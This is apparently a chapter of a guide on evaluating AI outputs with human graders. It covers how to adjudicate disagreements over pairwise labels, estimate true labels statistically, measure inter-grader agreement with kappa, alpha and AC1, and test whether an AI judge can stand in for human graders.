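The two graders disagreed on 72 of the 200 pairs. If one adjudicator judges all 72, that person decides 36% of the final labels, far more than any one grader in a pool of ten. Even a slight bias matters, because an adjudicator who gave X seven pairs that should have gone to Y would raise X's win rate by 3.5 points. The evaluator should therefore set the rules for adjudication before grading starts.

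### Which pairs to send

Two graders can disagree by preferring opposite responses, or by one calling a tie where the other has a preference. The second kind of disagreement is milder, because when a tie counts as half a win, choosing the wrong label shifts the total by half a win instead of a whole one. It is also common. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked an automated judge's verdicts on 292 pairs. They disagreed with 67 verdicts but preferred the opposite response in only 20 of those. In the other 47, they disagreed about whether the difference between the responses was large enough to name a winner. Of the 72 contested pairs here, 34 have opposite preferences and 38 have a tie against a preference.

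It is better to send all 72 to the adjudicator if the budget allows. An evaluator short of money could send only the 34 and settle the rest by a fixed rule, such as letting the preference stand, but that rule treats every tie as a failure to decide. Petrov and colleagues found that when two annotators independently compared mathematical proofs, both tended to record a tie where the proofs really were similar, so a tie was usually a real judgment. Two graders who name the same winner but differ on "slightly" or "much" don't need an adjudicator.

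An adjudication rule must not favour one outcome. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied how often coding models try to use a tool, and checked an automatic classifier against a person's labels on 98 outputs. The two differed on 13. A second review of only those 13 changed ten of the person's labels to match the classifier, which raised agreement from 86.7% to 96.9%. Agreement could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the outputs on which the two already agreed.

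Wang and Sang recognised the problem and started again with a second grader. They decided in advance that an adjudicator would review any item on which the two graders and the classifier did not all agree. There were 15 such items, and this time the adjudicator disagreed with the classifier on six. The share of the classifier's positive verdicts that held up was 95% after the one-sided review and 90% after the second. Reviewing only the pairs that the new model lost would inflate its win rate in the same way.

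### Who adjudicates, and what they may answer

Adjudicators usually have more expertise than the graders. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists used the medical records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to answer questions such as whether a patient was currently taking a drug. A senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The procedure would work equally well for comparing pairs of outputs.

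The people running an evaluation often have to adjudicate because nobody else is available. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) could find only two qualified graders per language, so they settled the conflicts themselves, changing 341 scores. People who run a study usually hope for a particular result, so if they have to adjudicate, the software should hide which system produced each output, just as it does for the graders.

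A senior adjudicator can still be wrong. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn against treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as error-free, because this distorts the error rates calculated for everyone else. If an adjudicator overlooks a refund policy that the model invented and grader 2 spotted, the records will wrongly show a mistake by grader 2.

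The adjudicator should have the same options as the graders, including a label that neither of them chose. Otherwise, on the 34 pairs where the graders preferred opposite replies, the adjudicator would have to name a winner even if the replies seemed equally good. In the myeloma study, the haematologist could adopt either oncologist's answer or give a third. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer independently. Moll and colleagues excluded questions that both oncologists, or the haematologist, had declined to answer.

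The adjudicator can have this freedom because their label is final by rule. If it counted only as a third vote, it might not produce a majority. In a study by Li and colleagues, three people compared reasoning traces using four labels, two of them kinds of tie, and each person chose a different label on 5 of 100 items.

For the 200 pairs, suppose the adjudicator gives 34 of the contested pairs to X and 28 to Y, and calls ten a tie:

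| | X better | Tie | Y better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders agreed | 70 | 14 | 44 | 128 |
| Adjudicator decided | 34 | 10 | 28 | 72 |
| **Final labels** | **104** | **24** | **72** | **200** |

The adjudicator picked a winner in at least 28 of the 38 pairs where one grader had called a tie and the other had stated a preference. The contested pairs also split more evenly between the systems than the agreed ones, as one would expect of harder pairs. With ties worth half a win, X's win rate is 58%. The earlier rule, by which a preference beats a tie and opposite preferences make a tie, gives the same rate and needs no extra judgments. The adjudicator's 72 judgments therefore made no difference to the win rate here, but they did provide a considered label for each contested pair.

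### What to record

The log should keep both original labels, the adjudicator's label, the order in which each person saw the responses, the time taken and a short reason. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels along with the final ones. Anyone can then recompute the result under another rule, or check whether the adjudicator sided with one grader unusually often.

Sorting the disagreements by cause is also worth the trouble. In the myeloma study, the two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 of 500 questions, and the haematologist settled another 143. These were the reasons:

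| Reason for adjudication | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers equivalent or interchangeable | 56 | 39.2% |
| Mistake too small to affect treatment | 52 | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that could affect treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or record | 10 | 7.0% |
| One oncologist gave no answer | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both right, at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

Agreement was low, at 65%, but only 12 of the 143 cases involved a difference that could change a patient's care. For pairs of customer replies, useful categories of disagreement would be a missed fact, a slip, an unclear instruction, a pair too close to call, and a software fault.

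That last category is easy to overlook. Wang and Sang's first grader saw outputs cut off at 2,400 characters, and in one case the cut removed the passage that mattered. The two graders agreed on 61 of the 62 items they had both seen in identical form.

### Should the adjudicator see the graders' labels?

The haematologist in the myeloma study saw both answers side by side, with the oncologists' comments and the documents they had cited. Wang and Sang's adjudicator saw the full outputs and nobody's labels, and sided with one grader on 11 of the 15 items and with the other on six. (The counts add up to more than 15 because on some items the two graders agreed and only the classifier differed.)

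Showing the adjudicator the graders' labels and reasons saves time and points out evidence that someone reading both replies afresh might miss. If grader 2 writes "the policy allows 14 days, not 30", the adjudicator can check that fact. Seeing the labels and reasons also makes it easier to explain why the graders disagreed.

A confident comment from a grader can persuade the adjudicator even when it is wrong. An adjudicator who knows the graders may also side with the one they respect more. A blind adjudicator gives a third independent opinion, which accuracy calculations usually assume.

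*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives some idea of how much comments can affect an adjudicator's verdict. Medical experts looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They judged each passage before seeing any comments, and could revise their verdict after reading comments from people or an AI model that had found an error in it. They initially saw no error in 22% of their judgments. After reading the comments, they changed over a third of those, or 8% of all judgments, to an error. Some of these changes must have been corrections, and others may have been undue influence. All the comments argued for an error, whereas in pairwise grading both graders can argue their case.

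Their two-step procedure is also the best of these options for pairs. The adjudicator records a label without seeing the graders' labels, then reads the graders' reasons and may change it. The log keeps both versions. If the second step changes many labels, the evaluator can check whether the reasons were facts or only opinions.

Having the two graders discuss their disagreement is cheaper than using an adjudicator. This works well when one of them has missed something, such as a price in the second paragraph, because the other can point it out in seconds. It works less well on questions of taste, where the more stubborn grader may win, and it doesn't add a third opinion.

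If graders settle pairs by discussion, they should keep their first labels. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted 25 responses into "corrected" and "not corrected" and agreed on 21 (84%) before reconciling the rest. One had counted 13 corrected responses and the other 11. Readers need those first counts to work out that both people labelled ten responses "corrected", and that the reconciled count could therefore be anything from 10 to 14, or 40% to 56% of the responses.

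### How much accuracy an adjudicator adds

Take the simplest case, with two options, one of them right. Each grader is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. There are three possible outcomes for a pair:

- Both graders are right, with probability *a*². The final label is right.
- One is right and the other wrong, with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). The pair goes to the adjudicator, who is right with probability *c*.
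- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)². They agree, so the wrong label becomes final.

Adding up the ways to end with the right label gives

final accuracy = *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*c*.

If each grader is right 80% of the time, this is 0.64 + 0.32*c*:

| Adjudicator's accuracy on contested pairs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.800 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 |
| 0.95 | 0.944 |
| 1.00 | 0.960 |

If the adjudicator is right half the time, the final accuracy is *a*, the same as that of one grader alone. An adjudicator as accurate as the graders gives the same accuracy as a majority vote of three, but with fewer labels. When *a* is 0.8, the average is 2.32 labels per pair instead of three.

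The relevant *c* is the adjudicator's accuracy on contested pairs, which are probably harder than the rest. An adjudicator who is right on 90% of all pairs might be right on only 75% of the contested ones, which would make the final accuracy 88%.

Double grading with an expert adjudicator is cheaper than having the expert grade every pair if an expert's label costs more than about three times a grader's (2 ÷ 0.68 = 2.9). It uses two grader labels per pair, but the expert sees only the 32% of pairs on which the graders disagree. Double grading also measures how often people agree, which one expert's labels can't. If the expert really is right 95% of the time on every kind of pair, having the expert grade everything would be slightly more accurate (0.95 compared with 0.944) and would need only one label per pair.

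If graders can also choose a tie, the calculation changes slightly, because two graders can give different wrong answers, and those pairs go to the adjudicator.

### Mistakes that both graders make

Even a perfect adjudicator can't raise the final accuracy above 96% in this example, because both graders choose the wrong answer on 4% of pairs and the adjudicator never sees those pairs. Passonneau and Carpenter give the same figure in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* as a reason not to equate agreement with quality.

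If two graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs. The real figure is likely to be higher, because graders often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 10% of pairs contain a well-written reply with an invented policy that fools every grader, and each grader is right eight times out of nine on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but both are now wrong on about 11% of pairs. An adjudicator who is right on 95% of the pairs they disagree on raises the final accuracy to only 88%. Raw agreement is 82%, compared with 68% when errors are independent, so the grading looks better even though both graders are wrong more often.

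The adjudicator should also judge a random sample of the agreed pairs, to check for errors that both graders made. If the adjudicator doesn't see labels, the software can mix these pairs with the contested ones so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. For the 200 pairs, adding 32 of the 128 agreed pairs to the 72 contested ones would make a list of 104. The sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the adjudicator would disagree with a grade that both graders gave. If the adjudicator disagreed with three of the 32, or 9%, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 25%. That is enough to show whether shared errors are a serious problem, and if they seem to be, the adjudicator should judge the remaining agreed pairs too.

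Klie and colleagues suggest checking at least 500 items, or the whole data set if it is smaller. They cite TACRED, a data set of labelled relations in text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but later researchers who checked everything put it at 23.9%. Chance alone would move an estimate from 300 items by only about three points, so the later researchers must have looked harder or applied a different standard. A larger sample would not have fixed that difference, although Klie and colleagues present the case as a lesson about sample size.

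In the myeloma study, Moll and colleagues discovered some wrong final answers by accident. They compared the 469 final answers with an AI system's and found 115 differences. The haematologist decided that in 11 of these the system was right and the final answer wrong. There may well be more than 11 errors, because the comparison could not reveal errors that the system shared with the doctors, and the haematologist who checked the differences had also done the adjudicating.

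### First graders who missed errors, and adjudicators who disagreed

Cecil and Freedman's study, from September 2026, is the most detailed test of what adjudication finds. Its initial graders were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They checked short sections of chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases for factual errors, rather than comparing pairs of answers. They disagreed about whether there was an error in 402 of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim. They agreed that there was an error in six sections and that there was none in the other 1,333.

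Ordinary adjudication would have covered only the 402 sections. Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, and they added 389 sections that only the model had flagged, 35 with errors that the researchers had planted and everyone had missed, and eight that people had flagged but GPT-5 had not. All 834 went to two separate groups of adjudicators: medical experts, and fact-checkers who had passed a skills test on the recruitment site Prolific.

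| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error confirmed | 692 (83%) | 596 (71%) |
| No error | 120 (14%) | 172 (21%) |
| Adjudicators split | 22 (3%) | 66 (8%) |
| Agreement where two people judged the same section | 81% | 67% |
| Share of errors that one first grader had marked | 21% | 20% |

A typical first grader therefore marked only about a fifth of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Not all the missed errors were trivial, since medical experts judged, before reading any comments, that 35% of the sections they reviewed were seriously wrong.

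Some of the gap arises because the adjudicators applied a different standard. They often counted faulty references and missing information as errors, though the first graders' instructions did not ask them to check for either. A reader looking for errors is also more likely to find one in a section that somebody has already flagged. "A fifth" therefore overstates how careless the first graders were, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

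When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, barely more than the roughly 80% expected by chance given that they answered "error" 89% of the time. The two groups of adjudicators agreed with each other on only 73% of sections. Another adjudicator could have produced noticeably different final labels, so an evaluator should have a second adjudicator independently judge at least some of the contested pairs.

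The choice of final labels also changed whether GPT-5 appeared useful. Only 2% of its alarms were correct when measured against the sections on which all the initial graders agreed, but 90% were correct when measured against the adjudicated labels. The 90% figure is inflated because GPT-5 had helped choose what the adjudicators saw. In new runs that had played no part in that choice, 81% or 82% of its alarms were correct, depending on the group of adjudicators.

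A grader checking a single answer passes it by default if they overlook an error, while a grader comparing two answers has to say something about both. But graders can miss details just as easily when they give an overall judgment. Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the first graders' most common overall rating was "fully accurate". A pairwise grader who reads that way will prefer the more fluent reply, and the second grader may do the same.

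### Estimating the right labels statistically

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to settle disagreements without an adjudicator. Dawid and Skene had several doctors' records of the same patients but didn't know which were right. Their method uses only the labels people gave to estimate both the right answers and each person's error rates.

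The model assumes that every pair has one right label. It describes each grader with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each response for each right label. For example, a grader might answer "X" for 90% of the pairs where X is better and for 30% of those where Y is better. This table is more informative than a single accuracy figure because it distinguishes a careless grader from one who leans toward X.

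The calculation goes in a circle:

1. Make a first guess at the right label for every pair, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Count how often each label is right, and fill in each grader's confusion matrix.
3. For each pair and each possible right label, multiply how common that label is by the probability that each grader would respond as they did. Divide by the total, so that the results for the pair add up to 1.
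4. Use these probabilities as the new guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 3 with an example in which the majority's answer is rejected. Adapted to pairwise grading, the example has X better on 20% of pairs and Y better on 80%. Two graders choose X and a third chooses Y.

| | If X is better | If Y is better |
|---|---|---|
| How common this is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
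| Grader 1 says X | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Grader 2 says X | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Grader 3 says Y | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that X is better is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The first two graders often say X when Y is better, so their votes are weak evidence for X, while the third rarely says Y by mistake. Even if X and Y were better equally often, the probability would be only 34%.

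The method can also correct a flaw in judging people against the majority. When two out of three people make the same mistake, the majority is wrong and their mistake counts as a correct answer. Walter and Irwig analysed 1,692 chest X-rays that three radiologists had each checked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Compared with the majority, the radiologists seemed to miss 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The statistical model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%.

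But the model needs at least three graders per item unless the evaluator adds other information. With two graders and two options, the model has five unknowns, which are how often X is better and two error rates for each grader. The table of their labels has four cells with a fixed total, so it gives only three independent numbers. With a tie option, as in the 200-pair table, there are 14 unknowns and eight independent numbers. Many sets of error rates would fit that table equally well, so the evaluator can't tell from it which grader is more accurate.

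Known right answers can help when each item has few labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to labels from two AI classifiers. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and assumed in advance that each classifier was more often right than wrong. With only two labels per item, the result can depend heavily on the starting values and assumptions. A rotating pool of graders causes a related problem, because most graders never see most pairs. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that it was unclear whether the data can determine the error rates at all when many labels are missing.

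The assumption most likely to fail is that graders' mistakes are independent given the right label. If two of three graders favor long replies, the model may estimate that those two are accurate and the third is not. Close pairs also break the assumption, because every grader is more likely to get them wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives every grader an ability and every item an ease, and sets the chance of a right label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). A grader with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with ease 1, but only 55% of the time on one with ease 0.1. GLAD accounts for hard pairs but not for preferences that graders share.

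Few researchers use these methods. Klie and colleagues found Dawid and Skene's model in only two of the papers they surveyed, and in another paper a majority vote had given better results than a statistical method. The model is most useful when many crowdworkers of uneven quality label each item, because it can discount the careless ones without anyone rereading the responses. With two competent graders and 72 contested pairs, an adjudicator is the better choice, because a person can check the refund policy to see which reply is right.

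## Measuring how far the graders agree

Agreement on the same labels can look weak or strong depending on the measure. In the earlier example of 200 double-graded pairs, the graders agreed on 128, including 14 that both called ties. Only one grader called a tie on 38 pairs, and the two chose opposite winners on the other 34.

### Three ways to count the same labels

Raw agreement is the share of pairs with matching labels, here 128 out of 200, or 64.0%. It treats every mismatch alike. An evaluator can instead give half credit to the milder mismatches, the 38 pairs on which only one grader called a tie, which raises agreement to (128 + 19) ÷ 200, or 73.5%.

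Some evaluators instead exclude every pair that either grader called a tie. Both graders named a winner on 148 pairs and chose the same winner on 114 of them, or 77.0%. This figure is the highest because the graders agreed on only 14 of the 52 excluded pairs.

Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 64% and 77% agreement from the same data. The best remedy is to publish the nine counts in the table of double labels, because readers can calculate any of the usual measures from them. Evaluators should at least say how they treated ties.

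The agreement rate also depends on what is counted as one judgement. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a test of when an AI assistant should act on a preference it remembers. Two annotators checked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of the individual replies but picked exactly the same set in only 62.0% of situations.

### Correcting for chance

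Two graders who never read the responses would still agree on some pairs. In the example, grader 1 chose X on 50% of pairs and grader 2 on 48%. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose X on 24.0% of pairs (0.50 × 0.48), both would call a tie on 2.7% (0.16 × 0.17), and both would choose Y on 11.9% (0.34 × 0.35). These add up to a chance agreement of 38.6%.

Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

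kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For the 200 pairs, kappa is (0.640 − 0.386) ÷ (1 − 0.386), or 0.41. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number. Leaving out ties raises kappa as well, to 0.53 on the remaining 148 pairs.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for partial disagreements. With linear weights, graders earn half credit when one marks a tie and the other prefers an output, so observed agreement is the 73.5% from above. Applying the same half credit to chance agreement raises it to 52.4%, and weighted kappa is (0.735 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524), or 0.44. Quadratic weights give three-quarters credit and produce 0.47, so a report of weighted kappa has to name the weights.

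Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha's expected disagreement is calculated from all 400 labels pooled together, regardless of who gave them. The pool holds 196 labels for X, 138 for Y and 66 ties, so two labels drawn at random differ 61.5% of the time. The graders differed on 36% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.615, or 0.41. A version for ordered labels treats a tie as halfway between X and Y and gives 0.47. Because alpha does not depend on who gave which label, it works with any number of graders and with pairs that have different numbers of labels, which makes it the natural choice when graders rotate. Fleiss' kappa also pools the labels but needs the same number on every pair.

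Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. The estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the options, divided by the number of options minus one, where *p* is the share of all labels that an option received. Here that is (0.250 + 0.138 + 0.226) ÷ 2, or 0.307, and AC1 is 0.48. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1, AC1 subtracts little for chance when nearly all the labels are the same, which is when kappa subtracts the most.

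| Measure | Result for the 200 pairs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 64.0% | Always worth reporting, with the tie rule |
| Half credit for a tie against a preference | 73.5% | When ties count as half a win |
| Ties excluded | 77.0% | Only beside a figure that includes ties |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | The same two graders, unordered labels |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.44 | The same two graders, ties between X and Y |
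| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41, or 0.47 with ordered labels | Rotating pools, missing labels, three or more graders |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.48 | One label dominates, and agreement on it matters |

### GDPval's agreement rate

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each expert's label as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's work and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two scores H1 and H2 as 1 − |H1 − H2|. This equals 1 when the labels match, 0.5 when only one is a tie and 0 when one expert prefers the model's work and the other prefers the human's. Its average is therefore the half-credit measure, which would be 73.5% on the 200 pairs.

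Human experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure, and with OpenAI's automated grader 65.7% of the time. The floor for comparison is about 50%, which a grader who tossed a coin between the two deliverables would average against anybody. A grader who called every pair a tie would score 58% against grader 1 in the example. If chance agreement in GDPval were 52.4%, as it is for the 200 pairs, weighted kappa would be 0.39 between experts and 0.28 between experts and the automated grader, so the gap of five percentage points would become a gap of 0.11 after correcting for chance.

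Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha, which they considered "less directly applicable" because their labels are ordered. The objection is fair for unweighted kappa, which treats one grader's tie and another's win as a complete disagreement, but weighted kappa and the ordered version of alpha can handle such labels. Alpha also allows different experts to grade each deliverable. The paper's formula already gives the observed agreement needed for linearly weighted kappa, so only the correction for chance was missing.

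That correction would have been useful, because chance agreement differs from model to model. GPT-4o beat the professionals outright 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who assigned wins at random at that rate would agree on 78% of pairs. For GPT-5, which won 39.0% of the time, they would agree on 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weaker models, and explained that these models' work is easier to tell from a human's and less likely to be preferred. Kappa for each model would have shown how far agreement exceeded chance.

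### When one label dominates

Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two graders never call ties and are each right on 90% of pairs, with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of pairs however often X is better. If X is better on half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If X is better on 95%, each grader picks X 86% of the time, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa drops to 0.25, even though the graders are just as accurate. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

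*PairPref* reports extreme cases of this in checks on the benchmark's own material. In one, the two annotators judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with none in common. They agreed on 97.75% of requests, just below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. AC1 for the same labels would be 0.98. Kappa is near zero because the annotators never rejected the same request, and AC1 is near one because they both accepted 391 of the 400.

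On another question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. On a third question, both accepted all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. But when the annotators judged whether a preference applied to a situation, which it did about half the time, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the dominant category doesn't show that annotators agree on the exceptions.

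*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), a test of Persian idioms, shows the same pattern. Two native speakers marked each idiom that a model produced as correct, real but wrong, or invented. On translations from English, they agreed on 95.85% of Qwen3-235B's answers, with a kappa of 0.584, and on 91.19% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with a kappa of 0.836. Because 94% of Qwen's translations were invented, the graders would agree on about 89% of its answers by chance. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the higher raw agreement on weak models to the ease of spotting an obviously invented idiom, which is also plausible.

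For idioms that Qwen wrote from a definition, the reported agreement of 94.0% and kappa of 0.58 seem inconsistent. Only about 70% of those answers were finally labelled invented, which puts chance agreement near 54% and kappa near 0.87. The annotators disagreed on just 6% of answers, so their own labels can hardly have differed much from the final ones, and one of the two reported figures is probably a mistake. Readers can run this check on any paper that gives the share of each label.

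When one system wins almost every comparison, graders often agree by chance. The three journal editors who compared human and AI peer reviews chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. Two graders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 77% of the time, so the editors' 80% agreement was barely above chance.

A simple way to deal with a dominant label is to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on a label is twice the number of pairs to which both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. For the 200 pairs, this gives 71% for X (140 of 196), 64% for Y (88 of 138) and 42% for ties (28 of 66). For the requests in *PairPref*, agreement on rejections would be 0%, which is easier to understand than a kappa of −0.010.

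### How much agreement is enough?

In 1977 the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested words for levels of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Many papers still quote these words, but Landis and Koch gave no evidence for the boundaries. Joseph Fleiss used different ones, calling values below 0.40 poor, values from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good and values above 0.75 excellent. Social scientists who use alpha commonly want at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. Agreement on the 200 pairs, where kappa and alpha are both 0.41, is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, "fair to good" on Fleiss's and too low for the data to be used under the usual standard for alpha.

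Fixed boundaries also don't account for how kappa depends on the grading design. Suppose two graders are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. With two equally common labels, they agree on 74.5% of items and kappa is 0.49. With three equally common labels, they agree on slightly fewer items, 73.4%, but kappa is 0.60. Adding a tie option may therefore raise kappa from "moderate" to nearly "substantial" without any improvement in the grading.

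How much agreement is needed depends on what the labels are for. If each label has to be right, for instance to train a model, 0.41 is poor. For an average over hundreds of pairs, it may be good enough, since random mistakes partly cancel out. *AltRA-Test* recommends agreement of at least 0.2 among people before testing whether an AI judge can replace them. Below that level, there may be too little shared judgment for an AI judge to reproduce.

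Whatever the threshold, an agreement figure from a sample needs a confidence interval. The usual method is to resample whole pairs:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep both graders' labels with each pair.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

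In the example, the range is roughly 57% to 71% for raw agreement and 0.31 to 0.52 for kappa, which covers parts of both "fair" and "moderate". With only 50 double-graded pairs, both ranges would be about twice as wide.

Resampling should keep related items together. Each test case in *PairPref* consists of two situations built around the same request, so Lu and colleagues resampled complete cases. An evaluator with several pairs per prompt should likewise resample prompts. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues resampled the grades each deliverable received but kept the deliverables fixed. Their intervals cover chance differences between graders but not between tasks, so they are probably too narrow for new tasks.

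### Figures that overstate agreement

Evaluators should calculate agreement from the labels that graders gave before any discussion or adjudication. Comparing each grader with the final labels gives a higher figure, because the final labels include many of the grader's own. Suppose two graders agree on 128 of 200 pairs (64%), and an adjudicator settles the other 72 by picking one of their two labels. On average, a grader then matches the final label on the 128 agreed pairs and half of the other 72, which makes 164 of 200 (82%).

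Comparing one judge with a majority of people causes a similar problem. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for steering how a language model builds an argument, and uses GPT-5-mini to judge the results. It checks this AI judge against 288 online participants, who compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and had to pick a winner. The AI judge matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two participants matched each other on 56.0%.

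The AI judge's 72% is its rate of agreement with the majority of about 58 labels per pair, while the participants' 56% is the rate at which two individuals agree. The majority of so many people is much steadier than any one of them, so the 16-point gap overstates the judge's advantage over a person. If each participant picks the majority's favourite with probability *p*, two participants agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 56% when *p* is 67%. The average participant therefore matches the majority at most 67% of the time, and less often if some pairs divide people more than others. The AI judge's 72% is still higher, but with 50 pairs its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, so the advantage could be chance.

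Averaging has the same effect on ratings. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts' agreement with each other on endorsing was 0.40, while two AI judges' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65. According to the paper, this does not mean the AI judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

### A fairer test of an AI judge

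A fair comparison gives the AI judge and the human grader the same target. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this by leaving out one person at a time. The test needs at least three graders and between 50 and 100 items. For pairwise labels it works like this:

1. Leave out one grader. For each pair, find the share of the remaining graders who chose the AI judge's label, and the share who chose the left-out grader's label.
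2. Calculate how often the AI judge's share was at least as high as the left-out grader's, and how often the reverse was true. Pairs with equal shares count for both.
3. Test whether the AI judge's rate is significantly higher than the grader's rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the AI judge is.
4. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

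Suppose the AI judge chooses X and the left-out grader chooses Y, while the other three graders choose X, X and a tie. The AI judge agrees with two of the three and the left-out grader agrees with none, so the pair counts for the AI judge. Both are compared only with the other three graders, so neither choice can be counted as matching itself.

The allowance needs to be chosen carefully, because at 0.20 an AI judge with a rate of 0.75 can pass against a grader with a rate of 0.85, given enough pairs. An allowance that large may be reasonable when the grader is an expensive specialist, but passing then does not show that the judge is as good as the specialist. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, and on nine of the sets at least one model passed with some choice of prompt.

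They also suggest averaging the AI judge's rates from step 2 to compare one AI judge with another. Bamberger and colleagues report 0.841 for theirs, meaning that 84.1% of the time it agreed with the other participants at least as well as the left-out participant did. This number is high partly because every pair on which the AI judge and the left-out participant chose the same argument counts in the AI judge's favour. Another participant in its place would make the same choice on 56% of pairs and should agree better with the others on about half of the rest, for a total of 78%. The AI judge's advantage over a typical participant is therefore about six percentage points.

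The test assumes that the same people label every item, which was not true of those 288 participants. For such pools, *AltRA-Test* repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each and replaces one of them with the AI judge's label. The AI judge passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10% of its all-human level. For example, if the human panels have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panels' alpha may fall to 0.34. The evidence that it has not fallen further must be significant at the 5% level.

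In trials of 18 models on 20 data sets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough. The result depended mostly on the task, so a pass on one kind of material is weak evidence of a pass on another. The plastics study's alpha of 0.118 is below the recommended minimum agreement of 0.2.

Both tests use the graders' shared judgment as the standard, so an AI judge that misses the same well-written mistakes as the graders will pass.

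### Published levels

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students compare 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers on university subjects. Any two of the students agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs, above the 60–75% that Jin and colleagues describe as common in earlier work. The table lists this result with others on pairwise human grading.

| Study | Task | Graders | Ties | Agreement |
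|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) | Answers to financial questions | Two, 50 pairs | Allowed, with explicit checks | 98% |
| Jin and colleagues (2025) | Chinese answers on university subjects | Three PhD students | Separate label | 77–80% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) | Professional work | Experts in the occupation | Half credit | 70.8% |
| Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) | Pictures drawn by writing code | Two, 350 pairs | Separate label | 70.6% |
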